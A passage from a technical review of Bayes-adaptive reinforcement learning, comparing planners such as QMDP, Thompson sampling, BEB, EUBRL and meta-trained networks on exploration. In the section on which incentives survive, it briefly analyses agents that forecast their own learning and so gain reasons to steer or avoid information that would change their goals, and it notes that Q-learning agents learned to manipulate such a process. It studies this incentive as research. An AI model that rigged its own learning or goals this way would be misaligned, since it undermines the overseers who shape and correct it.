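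They prove that the first method generates the same distribution of simulated histories as the second in the limit of many simulations, and outline why both converge to the solution of the Bayes-adaptive POMDP. They also warn that convergence doesn't ensure that the agent will learn the true model. An agent that never observes the state directly may remain unsure which set of counts is right, however long it acts.

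### Learned beliefs

BAMCP avoids belief updates inside the search because they take a lot of computation. A neural network can reduce that computation. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, February 2026) presents a planner that uses a trained network to turn each history into an approximate belief. The belief is a normal distribution over 32 numbers that describe the current task. Adding one observation takes the same small amount of computation however long the history is.

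The planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates a group of possible futures, called particles, in parallel. Each particle has a physical state and a belief, so the planner represents each future belief explicitly, unlike BAMCP. At every step, the planner chooses an action for each particle, predicts the reward and next state, and updates the particle's belief with the network. It periodically copies the more promising particles and drops the others. The agent also trains its policy on the actions that do well in the search.

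This makes the forecast only as good as the network. De Vries and colleagues partly correct the network's errors by reweighting the particles according to how well each possible task explains the latest simulated observation. But the correction covers only one step and treats the network's previous belief as exact.

The method was tested on two small problems. In the first, the agent had six episodes of ten steps to find a hidden goal in a grid and return to it. In the second, it had 20 attempts to find a high point of an unknown function. Each setting had 30 training runs. In the grid, performance improved clearly as the planner went from 8 particles and one step of lookahead to 32 particles and four steps. Since both numbers rose together, the experiment doesn't show which one helped. In the function task, the planner always looked one step ahead, and more particles made the results slightly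 worse. The learning curves soon leveled off in both problems and then declined a little.

The deepest search covered only four steps of a sixty-step task. A second network estimated the value of the remaining steps from the state and belief at the end of the search. Much of the forecast of future learning must therefore come from that estimate. This resembles the generalization that Guez and colleagues had suggested, since the network can apply what it has learned about one belief to similar ones.

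De Vries and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that the method is faster and more data-efficient than earlier ones. Their only baseline, a recurrent network trained without planning, did not learn at all, which they say may be due to poor tuning. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

### Goals that depend on the past

In all the planners so far, the reward depends only on the current state and action. That doesn't work for a goal like "visit A, then B, then C", because reaching C counts only if the agent has already visited A and B. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, September 2026) extends BAMCP to such goals. The goal is written as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and repetition. The method translates this formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state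 records how much of the task is complete.

Each node of the search tree combines the physical state, the belief and the automaton's state. Like BAMCP, the planner draws one world at the root, but it also updates the belief during the simulation so that it can label the nodes. If the automaton reaches a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task, the simulation stops with a value of 0.

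Hau and Abate tested the planner on a slippery 10 × 10 grid and on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Cartpole has continuous states, so the planner can't count transitions and instead uses a set of neural networks as its possible worlds. Its belief is a list of the networks' probabilities.

| Task | Measure | New planner | BAMCP without the automaton | Method without a model |
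|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three places in order | success rate | 99.8% | 7.8% | 99.5% |
| Keep returning to two places | completed cycles | 4.54 | 0.08 | 3.94 |
| Balance the pole, avoid unsafe zones and keep returning to one place | success rate | 100% | – | 100% |

The difference between 99.8% and 7.8% shows that a planner needs to track how much of its task is complete. Both planners planned over beliefs, so the difference isn't evidence for doing that. The method without a model had almost the same final success rate as the new planner but took longer to learn. It needed 125 training episodes for the first task and 220 for the last, while the new planner needed 75 and 160.

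Those savings could come from having a model, from planning over future beliefs, or from both. To tell which, an experiment would need a planner that has the same model and automaton but treats its current belief as fixed.

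## Which approximations stop modeling future learning?

Treating the current belief as fixed is the simplest way to avoid searching through future beliefs, but several other shortcuts do too. All of them still update the agent's belief after each real observation. They differ in what the planner assumes about the agent's future beliefs. The three-pull problem shows the effect of each assumption. The safe arm pays 0.55, and the uncertain arm's success rate θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The Bayes-optimal policy tries the uncertain arm first and averages 1.725.

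### Fixed-belief planning

As before, a fixed-belief planner never tries the uncertain arm, because it expects a total reward of 1.50 from three pulls of that arm and 1.65 from three pulls of the safe arm.

In return, the planner has to solve only one ordinary MDP, whose transition rule is the average over the agent's current belief. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) calls this the "mean MDP" and reports its results on two standard tests of 1,000 steps each. In Chain, which has five states and some randomness in the effects of actions, it earned 3,078, compared with 3,473 for the best method. In Loop, which has nine states and no randomness, it earned 233, compared with 395. One likely reason the gap is proportionally larger in Loop is that chance never takes the agent anywhere it did not plan to go, so it learns less by accident.

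### QMDP: all uncertainty disappears after one step

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut for POMDPs called QMDP. For each possible world w, the planner calculates the value each action would have if it knew that w was the real world. It then averages these values under its current belief:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(w | h) Q\*(s, a, w), with the sum running over the worlds w.

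*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming all uncertainty disappears after a single step. In the three-pull problem, the planner expects to know θ after the first pull, whichever arm it chooses, so it never gives up immediate reward to gain information. An agent that knows θ averages 0.651 per pull, so the planner values the uncertain arm at 0.50 + 2 × 0.651 = 1.80 and the safe arm at 0.55 + 2 × 0.651 = 1.85. It takes the safe arm, learns nothing, and makes the same mistake before the next pull.

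QMDP overestimates what the agent can earn, while fixed-belief planning underestimates it in this problem. Suppose someone offers to buy all three pulls in advance. A Bayes-optimal agent would refuse an offer of 1.70 and accept 1.80. A fixed-belief planner would accept 1.70 because it expects to earn only 1.65. A QMDP planner would refuse 1.80 and then earn 1.65.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose the uncertain arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the agent has 1,000 pulls. One pull of that arm would reveal which it is, and a Bayes-optimal agent would average about 775. A QMDP planner still compares 0.50 with 0.55 on every pull, so it always chooses the other arm and earns 550.

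*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) concludes that planners of this kind have no incentive to gain information. They may still gather some while postponing a risky choice. In the cue-arm task, where the agent can't switch after choosing an outer arm, QMDP gives each outer arm an expected preference of 0 and the cue 1.2, so it visits the cue. It would give the same score to an arm that gave no reward and revealed nothing, because either one postpones the risky choice. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as incidental, much as Tse called such learning accidental.

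### Counting a single update

Operations researchers use a rule called the knowledge gradient, which models exactly one belief update. The agent plans as if it will learn from the next pull and then use one arm for all the remaining pulls. In the three-pull problem, the uncertain arm has an expected reward of 0.50 on the first pull. Each later pull has an expected reward of 2/3 if the first succeeds, or 0.55 from the safe arm if it fails, which averages to 0.608. The total is 0.50 + 2 × 0.608 = 1.717. Starting with the safe arm gives 1.65, so the agent explores.

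Both totals are 0.008 too low because the rule leaves out the chance to learn from the second pull too, but these equal errors cancel when the totals are compared. With two pulls left, only one update can still affect a choice, so the rule is exact. It therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy throughout and averages 1.725.

The rule fails when no single result can change the agent's choice but several results could. Suppose the agent has already seen four successes and four failures from the uncertain arm and has 100 pulls left. Its estimate is 1/2, and one more success would raise it only to 6/11, or 0.545. The rule therefore assigns no value to the next result, and the agent takes the safe arm 100 times.

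Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 7/12, or 0.583. If the agent tried the arm, gave up at the first failure, and stayed with it after two successes, it would earn 0.84 more on average than by always taking the safe arm. The reward-only planner in Tileworld had the same problem, since two scans weren't worthwhile but four would have been.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws one world from the agent's current belief and acts as if that world were real, without predicting any belief updates. In the three-pull problem, it tries the uncertain arm whenever the θ it draws is above 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. BAMCP also draws worlds from the current belief, but it draws thousands and compares actions by their average returns.

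The probability of exploring is 45% whether the agent has one pull left or a thousand. Over three pulls, this gives an average total of about 1.63, slightly less than the agent would get by never trying the uncertain arm. The method also never chooses an action that is useful only for its information. In the cue-arm task, an agent that knew the better arm would go straight to it, so the method never sends the agent to the cue, whichever world it samples.

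In an MDP, the agent usually has to keep one sampled world for several steps, since reaching an unfamiliar state may take many consistent moves. *Learning is planning* (2012) describes an early version by Strens that draws a new world only after using the old one for a set number of steps.

The main argument for Thompson sampling is its long-run performance. Researchers measure this by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true world from the start. Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved in 2013 that, in tasks that restart at regular intervals, Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over the prior, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

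### A bonus in place of the forecast

An exploration bonus also leaves the belief fixed during planning. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, derive the size of such a bonus from the forecast it replaces. Their method, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), solves

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, h) V(s′) }, where the sum is over next states s′.

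Here n(s, a) is the agent's total count for that state and action, including the counts in its prior, and the planner keeps the history h fixed at every step of the plan. One new observation can shift the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Kolter and Ng use this limit to prove that, with β = 2H² for a horizon of H steps, the bonus always covers what future updates could add, so the planner never values a state below its Bayes-optimal value.

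The main theorem for BEB guarantees that, with high probability, it comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial but can be very weak. In the Chain experiment, H was 6, so with ε = 0.1 the theorem allows about 47 million steps outside that margin, while the runs lasted only 5,000 steps.

The theorem also leaves open when the bad steps happen. Its proof relies on beliefs hardly changing once the counts are large, when forecasting those changes would add almost nothing. The bad steps could therefore include the whole early period, when planning for future learning matters most.

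In the three-pull problem, H = 3, so the theorem requires β = 18. The uncertain arm's first bonus is then 18/3 = 6, although its reward is at most 1. The agent would choose that arm on all three pulls and get an average total reward of 1.50. Any β between 0.15 and 0.25 would reproduce the Bayes-optimal policy, but a designer can find that range only by solving the problem first. In Chain, the theorem requires β = 72, but Kolter and Ng got their best results with β = 2.5.

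Kolter and Ng also prove that if a bonus is at most β/nᵖ for some p above 1/2, then in some MDP the agent has more than a 15% chance of staying clearly below the best policy forever. (Amin and colleagues give the condition as p ≤ 1/2, but the theorem and its proof require p > 1/2.) The proof uses a known arm and an unknown arm that is slightly better. The typical error in the agent's estimate shrinks like 1/√n. If the bonus shrinks faster, an unlucky run of results can push the estimate plus the bonus below the known arm's payoff. The agent then leaves the better arm for good, because that arm's count and bonus stop changing.

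This applies to BEB, whose bonus falls as 1/n. Kolter and Ng point out that Bayes-optimal agents can fail in the same way. PAC-MDP methods aim to come close to the best policy for the real MDP, so they need to explore more. One of them, MBIE-EB, uses a bonus of β/√n. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that BEB can use the smaller bonus because it tries to match only the Bayes-optimal policy.

It isn't clear which bonus works better in practice. Kolter and Ng found that BEB beat MBIE-EB on the Chain problem with β tuned for both, but they warn that the problem is too small for a rigorous comparison. In Ma and Lee's Chain results, MBIE-EB was slightly ahead, 3,462 to 3,430.

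A related method, BOLT, adds optimism to the belief update instead of the reward. It plans as if it had seen a few extra transitions to whichever next state would be best. With one imaginary success, it would estimate the untried arm's success rate at 2/3 and try it. According to *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012), BOLT has a tighter guarantee than BEB and seems less sensitive to tuning.

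### EUBRL: rewarding present uncertainty

Ma and Lee object that adding a bonus to an uncertain reward estimate can mislead the planner, because the estimate may be wrong to begin with. Their method, EUBRL, gives the estimate less weight while the agent is uncertain:

guided reward = (1 − P_U) × expected reward + P_U × E, where P_U = E/E_max.

E measures how much an action's result differs across the worlds the agent considers possible, multiplied by a scaling factor η. E_max is the largest value of E and usually depends on the prior. The planner then solves an MDP with this guided reward and its current belief, so it still doesn't predict how that belief will change.

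Suppose the agent in the three-pull problem measures disagreement by the standard deviation of θ, which starts at 0.289, and sets E_max to the starting value of E. P_U is then 1 for the uncertain arm, and its guided reward is 0.289η. With η = 1, that reward is below 0.55, so the agent never tries the arm.

With η = 2, the guided reward for the uncertain arm starts at 0.58, so the agent pulls it. A success then reduces the guided reward to 0.51, because the drop in uncertainty lowers it more than the better estimate raises it. The agent returns to the safe arm whether the pull succeeds or fails, and averages 1.60. With η = 2.4, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy and averages 1.725. A planner that forecast its own updates would not give up reward for information and then ignore it, but an agent using the guided reward can.

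EUBRL's guarantees are strong in the long run. Its regret over T steps is at most about

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and rewards are at most 1. For large T, this nearly matches the best bound that any method can achieve. The result extends to a broad class of priors, including Dirichlet counts for transitions combined with normal distributions for rewards.

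For short runs, the bound may be too loose to be informative. With five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and 1,000 steps, its two terms add up to about 29,000, but the regret can't exceed 20,000. The bound also measures regret against an agent that knows the real MDP, so it doesn't show that EUBRL is close to Bayes-optimal under its prior.

Ma and Lee identify two ways the method can fail. Under one common prior, uncertainty depends on how much the observed rewards vary, so it can shrink too quickly when rewards are nearly constant. A confident but wrong prior can also leave too little uncertainty to drive exploration. In their example, with η = 1, the agent keeps choosing the worse of two arms with high probability.

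In the experiments, EUBRL had the highest average in both Chain and Loop:

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| MBIE-EB | 3,462 | – |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Fixed-belief planning | 3,078 | 233 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | – |

EUBRL's lead over MBIE-EB is smaller than EUBRL's standard error of 16, so these results don't show which is better. The gap between the bonus methods and fixed-belief planning is much clearer. BEETLE, which does plan over future beliefs, had the lowest score in Chain, so a rough approximation of the right objective can do worse than a good solution to a simpler one. EUBRL's score in Loop is slightly above the 387.6 that BAMCP earned in separate tests on what appears to be the same problem.

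EUBRL had a clearer advantage in the larger tests. In DeepSea, the main reward is in the far corner of a grid, and each move toward it carries a small penalty. Thompson sampling scaled poorly as the grid grew, and Ma and Lee suspect that it sampled new worlds too often. With a more exploratory prior, EUBRL solved a random version of the task in all 20 runs at every size. In their own LazyChain task, the agent can do nothing without penalty, walk to a small reward that only offsets the penalty for walking, or walk the other way to a larger reward. EUBRL again succeeded more often than the other methods. Both tasks are built to reward persistent exploration, so these results are weak evidence about tasks in which exploring is rarely worthwhile.

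### Do model-free methods solve a different problem?

Model-free methods learn the values of actions without learning a transition rule. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing Bayesian versions of these methods would not become Bayes-optimal even with unlimited computation, because they optimize the wrong objective.

These methods fall into two groups. Some, including several that use Gaussian processes or dropout to represent uncertainty, apply the current belief to every later step, as in fixed-belief planning. Others, including BootDQN+Prior, average each action's value across the possible worlds, as in QMDP. In both groups, the learned values don't depend on the agent's future history, so they can't reflect that a physical state is worth more to the agent after it has learned something useful.

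This diagnosis is convincing, but the proof for the second group has a problem. Fellows and colleagues define the group's policy as choosing the action with the highest average value. Their theorem instead describes an agent that mixes the optimal policies for the different worlds in proportion to their probabilities. This is Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step, which can behave very differently from the policy they defined.

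The difference shows up in their own counterexample, a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger never moves. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with gold, loses 500 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening, with γ = 0.9. If it knew where the tiger was, it would take the gold at every step, which is worth 100. Opening the wrong door would cost 500 and reveal the tiger, so it is worth −500 + 0.9 × 100 = −410. (The paper gives −155 for the wrong door, which is actually the average of −410 and 100.)

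The mixture policy opens a door at random, because an agent that knew the tiger's location would never listen. Opening a door at random has an expected value of −155, while listening has an expected value of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, so the policy that maximizes average value listens.

The policy that Fellows and colleagues first defined even listens for the right length of time. When the agent listens, it hears the correct side with probability 0.85 and the wrong side with probability 0.1. If the remaining 0.05 carries no information, the policy listens until it has heard one side two more times than the other, then opens the opposite door. Solving Bellman's equation for the BAMDP gives the same policy. The counterexample therefore works against the mixture policy but not against this one.

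BootDQN+Prior does choose actions by drawing from its posterior, so the mixture may be closer to how it behaves, although it keeps each draw for a whole episode. The broader conclusion is correct, since QMDP earns 1.65 in the three-pull problem instead of 1.725. With the arm whose reward is either always 1 or always 0, QMDP's loss grows without limit as the number of pulls increases.

The Bayesian exploration network (BEN) uses a recurrent network to estimate the value of each action from the agent's whole history. The target for each value is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, given the history extended by one step. Future learning therefore affects present values, as it does in a BAMDP. Two other networks represent the randomness in these targets and the agent's uncertainty about them. BEN becomes Bayes-optimal only if training fully solves its optimization problem,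 but in practice it takes a limited number of training steps after each observation.

Fellows and colleagues tested BEN on a 7 × 7 grid surrounded by doors. Four doors hid victims and eight hid hazards. The agent received a reward of 10 for rescuing a victim and a penalty of 100 for hitting a hazard. It could also listen for noisy clues about their locations, with a penalty of 1 each time. BootDQN+Prior did not learn to listen. In a single-episode test after prior training, BEN rescued about as many victims as a version of itself without access to history, but hit roughly a tenth as many hazards.

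However, the version without history lacked memory as well as foresight. It had its latest clues but could not combine them with earlier ones, while a real fixed-belief or QMDP planner would keep an updated belief. The comparison shows that remembering clues matters in this task. Measuring the value of forecasting future beliefs would require an agent that remembers all its clues but plans as if it will learn nothing more.

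### Exploring where a Bayes-optimal agent would stop

An agent that doesn't model its future learning can also learn which arm is better when a Bayes-optimal agent would not. In the infinite-horizon version of the two-arm problem with γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent permanently abandons the uncertain arm if the first pull fails, even if θ is actually 0.6. A Thompson-sampling agent with the same belief still tries that arm about 20% of the time. It expects to lose about 0.22 on the next try, but it keeps trying the arm until it learns that the arm is better.

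The same persistence helps against the dogmatic prior that assigned hell a probability of about 91%. A Thompson-sampling agent would draw a world from the rest of that prior about 9% of the time. If the best policy in that world deviates from the one the prior enforces, the agent will deviate too and find out whether hell exists.

If hell does exist, though, the agent has lost all its future reward, and the usual guarantees would hardly reflect this loss. Ma and Lee measure regret at each step from the agent's current state, and Kolter and Ng's theorem also starts there. If an experiment breaks a machine so that it never gives reward again, the regret at every later step is zero, because even an agent that knew everything would get nothing from it. A Bayes-adaptive planner accounts for the lost future reward before it runs the experiment.

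Thompson sampling and bonuses therefore suit a long-running agent that can recover from its mistakes, especially if the designer doesn't trust the prior. Forecasting is more valuable when the agent has little time, when an action is useful only for the information it provides, or when a mistake could be permanent.

### Which incentives survive

A planner that doesn't forecast its own learning also has fewer reasons to influence it. The child who could choose its career by choosing which parent to ask did so because it predicted how each answer would change its goal. A fixed-belief planner would expect to keep its present mixture of goals, so neither answer would seem better. A bonus might lead it to ask a parent, but would not favor the parent with the more profitable answer.

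This applies only to incentives that come from the planning calculation. Q-learning agents in the grid version learned to manipulate the process without forecasting. BEN's values depend on the whole history, so training could give it the same incentive.

In the table, "avoid" means refusing information because of what the agent would later believe or want. Any of these agents may still turn down an informative action because of the resources it would use or how other people would react.

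| Method | What it predicts about its own beliefs | Average in the three-pull problem | Seek information? | Avoid information? | Steer its learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive planning | every later update and the choices that follow | 1.725 | yes, when it improves later choices enough | yes, if it expects the result to make things worse | yes, if the learning process is riggable |
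| Fixed-belief planning | no change | 1.65 | no | no | no |
| QMDP | complete knowledge after the next action | 1.65 | no, but it may learn while postponing a risky choice | no | no |
| Knowledge gradient | one update, then no change | 1.725 | yes, if one result could change its choice | yes, but only for the next update | yes, but only for the next update |
| Thompson sampling | no change, since it treats the sampled world as certain | 1.63 | no, but it explores through random draws | no | no |
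| BEB | no change | 1.50 with β = 18; 1.725 with β = 0.2 | only through the bonus | no | no |
| EUBRL | no change | 1.60 with η = 2; 1.725 with η = 2.4 | only through the guided reward | no | no |
| BEN | no explicit forecast, but it learns the values of longer histories | not tested | yes, if training succeeds | possible | possible |

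## Do trained neural networks learn to plan over their own updates?

In all these methods, a designer decides whether the planner forecasts its own learning. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer instead trains a neural network on many related tasks and lets training find a policy that takes future learning into account. The network has weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and a memory that changes at every step. While the network works on a task, its weights stay fixed and it adapts only through its memory. This is called in-context adaptation.

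### Why training favors the Bayes-optimal policy

Each training trial starts with a task w, drawn at random from a distribution p(w). The network begins with an empty memory and spends T steps on the task. At step t, it combines its old memory with its latest input x_t, which contains the current state, its last action and the reward for that action:

m_t = g(m_{t−1}, x_t; u), where u stands for the weights.

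The network then chooses an action based on m_t. Training adjusts u to increase the average return over trials:

J(u) = Σ p(w) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | u, w], with the sum running over the tasks w.

A Bayesian agent with the prior p(w) has the same objective as the network. Because w is not an input to the network, its policy can depend only on the history, and the best policy of that kind is the Bayes-optimal one. The training tasks serve as the prior, so nobody has to write one down.

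The network also doesn't need to calculate a posterior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the training process already filters its data by Bayes' rule. Among the trials that reach a history h, each task w appears in proportion to P(w | h), for the same reason that root sampling works in BAMCP. In the three-pull problem, training therefore fits the network's choices after a first success to the correct estimate of 2/3.

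The network can choose differently after a success than after a failure only if its memory differs between the two. It doesn't need to store the whole history, since the counts of successes and failures are enough here. Training therefore pushes the memory to hold whatever part of the belief matters for later choices.

Early exploration is worthwhile because J(u) covers the whole trial, so better choices later can make up for a lower expected reward on the first pull. If the designer erased the memory after every pull, the safe arm would always be the best choice.

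The same reasoning applies to prediction. Suppose a network gives each possible sequence x a probability π(x), and training minimizes the average of −ln π(x) over tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that the minimum is at

π(x) = Σ p(w) P(x | w), with the sum running over the tasks w,

which is the Bayesian mixture of the tasks' own predictions. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, such a network would give a second head a probability of 68% after seeing the first.

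Designers can also choose which rewards count. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes objectives that ignore rewards from the first few episodes of a trial. A robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen could use those episodes to open every cabinet. The best policy is still Bayes-optimal, but for a problem in which early rewards are zero, so the robot can take more risks while it explores.

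### RL² and VariBAD

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network this way. A recurrent network carries its memory from one step to the next, and this one kept its memory across all the episodes of one task and cleared it before the next task. The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the weights and a fast one that the network runs in its memory. The table gives the network's average total reward in some of the bandit tests, where each arm's success rate came from a uniform distribution.

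| Test | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | Always the best arm so far | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 85.2 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 405.8 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 463.7 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, an agent that always chose the best arm so far did almost as well as RL², so that test reveals little about exploration. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, RL² clearly beat that agent and scored close to the Gittins index. A trained network can slightly outscore the index in a short run because the index is optimal only for an endless, discounted series of pulls, and because Duan and colleagues used approximations of it.

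In small random MDPs, RL² had the highest score after 10 episodes, at 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the exploration bonus method BEB. After 100 episodes it scored 1,913.7, behind an optimistic form of Thompson sampling at 1,973.9. In a maze navigated from camera images, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, when the network's memory could include the target's location. Occasionally the network lost this information and kept exploring.

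RL² leaves the network free to organize its memory. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave the belief a separate part of the network. An encoder turns the history into a normal distribution q_t over a short list of numbers z that describe the task. During training, a decoder has to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial from z, including those still to come. The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing

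E[ln P(whole trial | z)] − D[q_t ‖ q_{t−1}], with z drawn from q_t.

This objective has the same form as variational free energy but with the opposite sign, so it rewards accurate predictions and penalizes large changes in belief. The policy receives the physical state and the belief, which together make up the state of a BAMDP.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent searched the cells that could still contain the goal, and the decoder predicted no reward in cells it had already visited. From the second episode on, a Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD did so from the third episode, while Thompson sampling needed six episodes. Of the five methods compared on simulated robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted to a new task within the first episode. But in two of the four robot tests, the agent only had to work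 out whether to run forward or backward. The first few rewards can reveal that, so these tests required little exploration.

When VariBAD acts, it turns the history into a belief and the belief into an action, without using the decoder or any search. All the computation that weighs future learning therefore happens during training. VariBASed, described earlier, adds a search over learned beliefs.

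Researchers have since varied the objective and increased the scale. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), standard meta-training produces agents that optimize only the average return, while a modified version produces agents that are sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Bayes-optimality therefore comes from the average in J(u), not from memory alone. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) trace the development from RL² to Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general agent whose training included an automated curriculum of tasks.

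### A look inside the trained networks

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small tasks. In ten tasks, the network predicted random observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it played a two-armed bandit. Each trial had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each task.

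The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. They made nearly the same predictions, and in the bandits they earned about the same rewards. The researchers compared rewards there because several policies can be optimal. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution. In the illustrated examples, they continued to do well when a trial ran for 30 steps.

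Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states by training a second network to translate the first network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's state, such as its counts of successes and failures. The Bayes-optimal agent gave the same output as the first network when it started from the translated state. Translation in the other direction was less accurate. The Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the first network may store these as two different memories, because training doesn't reward it for keeping its summary as short as possible. No rule can translate one state into both memories.

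The internal evidence is weaker than it may seem. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often recover the Bayes-optimal state about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. They suspect that a large random network gives nearly every history its own memory state, so a translator can recover counts that training did not put there. If the counts can be recovered and the behavior matches, the outputs will match almost automatically, so that match adds little evidence that the network calculates with counts.

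The experiment also leaves open whether the networks represent their future beliefs. The Bayes-optimal agent in the bandit tasks used Gittins indices that the researchers had computed in advance, so even it did no forecasting during play. In the three-pull problem, a network could choose correctly after learning only the last column of the ten-row table, which names the better arm in each situation. It would not need to represent the expected totals, which depend on the forecast. Its behavior would still reflect the value of future learning, because training had favored policies that explored when exploration was worthwhile.

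Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. When they replaced the network's memory with a short window of recent observations, performance fell sharply.

### Training a language model to reconsider

A language model can use its context, the text it has read and written so far, as memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Beyond Markovian* whether training can teach a model to use that memory to notice when an approach is failing and switch to another. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems doesn't guarantee this, because a model can earn full reward by memorizing the training answers. In one test, a model limited to 32 tokens per response learned to skip its reasoning and give only the answer. It reached the same training accuracy as a model allowed 1,024 tokens,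 but did worse on new problems.

This argument is strongest when the model can memorize every training problem. If it can't, reconsidering a mistake may increase the reward under the ordinary objective too, because the model can adapt its next step to the text it has already written.

Their method, BARL, treats each candidate answer i as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. It maximizes

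E[Σ Σ P(i | h_t) r_i(s_t, a_t)], with the sums running over the steps t and the hypotheses i.

For each training problem, the model writes five solutions, and their answers join the correct one as hypotheses. BARL divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens and averages the value of a step over the hypotheses, weighting each one by

(the model's probability for answer i) × exp(−β × total mismatch for answer i).

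The mismatch is the difference between the rewards observed so far and those that hypothesis i predicts. Suppose the model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and their mismatches are 1.5 and 0.1. With β = 1, A's share of the total weight falls to 33% and B's rises to 67%, so training favors steps that would be useful if B were correct.

Unlike QMDP, BARL evaluates one policy under all the hypotheses, so it doesn't assume that the model will discover the right answer after the next step. But the observed rewards depend on the correct answer and are unavailable at test time, so the trained model has to judge from its text alone whether an approach has failed. A theorem in the paper shows that an adaptive policy's expected return can be exponentially higher than a fixed policy's. For example, with 1,024 equally likely answers, a fixed guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right,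 while an agent that can test each answer will eventually find the right one. This result is limited in practice because a model solving a math problem usually can't test its answers this way.

Zhang and colleagues first used a toy task in which a small network had to produce the same token three times in a row within 29 steps. The target token was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorized 000 and 111 and generalized poorly, while BARL also learned to try 222. BARL did even better when its hypotheses included only 000, 111 and 222. But its training value in this task was 1 for any triplet among the hypotheses that had not yet appeared, so the designers had included the test answer in the prior and rewarded the network for trying it.

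The main experiments used three language models and four sets of math problems. One comparison method, GRPO, rewards correct final answers. The other also rewards steps that increase the model's probability for the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
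| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

BARL is consistently more accurate than the progress method, but only by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. For the 8B model, its lead over GRPO is 0.4 points, no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. BARL reduced token use by more. In tests on the smallest model, it needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and 50% fewer than GRPO. The untrained model reconsidered its work more often than the BARL model but was less accurate, so frequent reconsideration is not a sign of useful exploration.

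### Language models in bandit problems

Most of a language model's initial training is text prediction. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that this pushes the model to draw Bayesian conclusions from its context. But the objective includes no return that the model could increase by exploring, so there is less reason to expect it to seek evidence.

Early tests are consistent with this. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) reports that most of the set-ups tested often produced "suffix failures", in which the model never chose the best arm again after the first few rounds. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts future rewards sometimes abandons the best arm too, so one such failure doesn't prove bad planning. But the set-ups examined in detail failed this way much more often than Thompson sampling or a standard exploration-bonus method.

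How well language models explore depends on the wording of the prompt. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that, in bandits with three and five arms, models often settled early on a poor arm unless the prompt included an instruction to explore. With explicit instructions, they explored significantly better, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. The instruction contains no information about the arms, so these models could apparently explore but did not infer that the task called for it.

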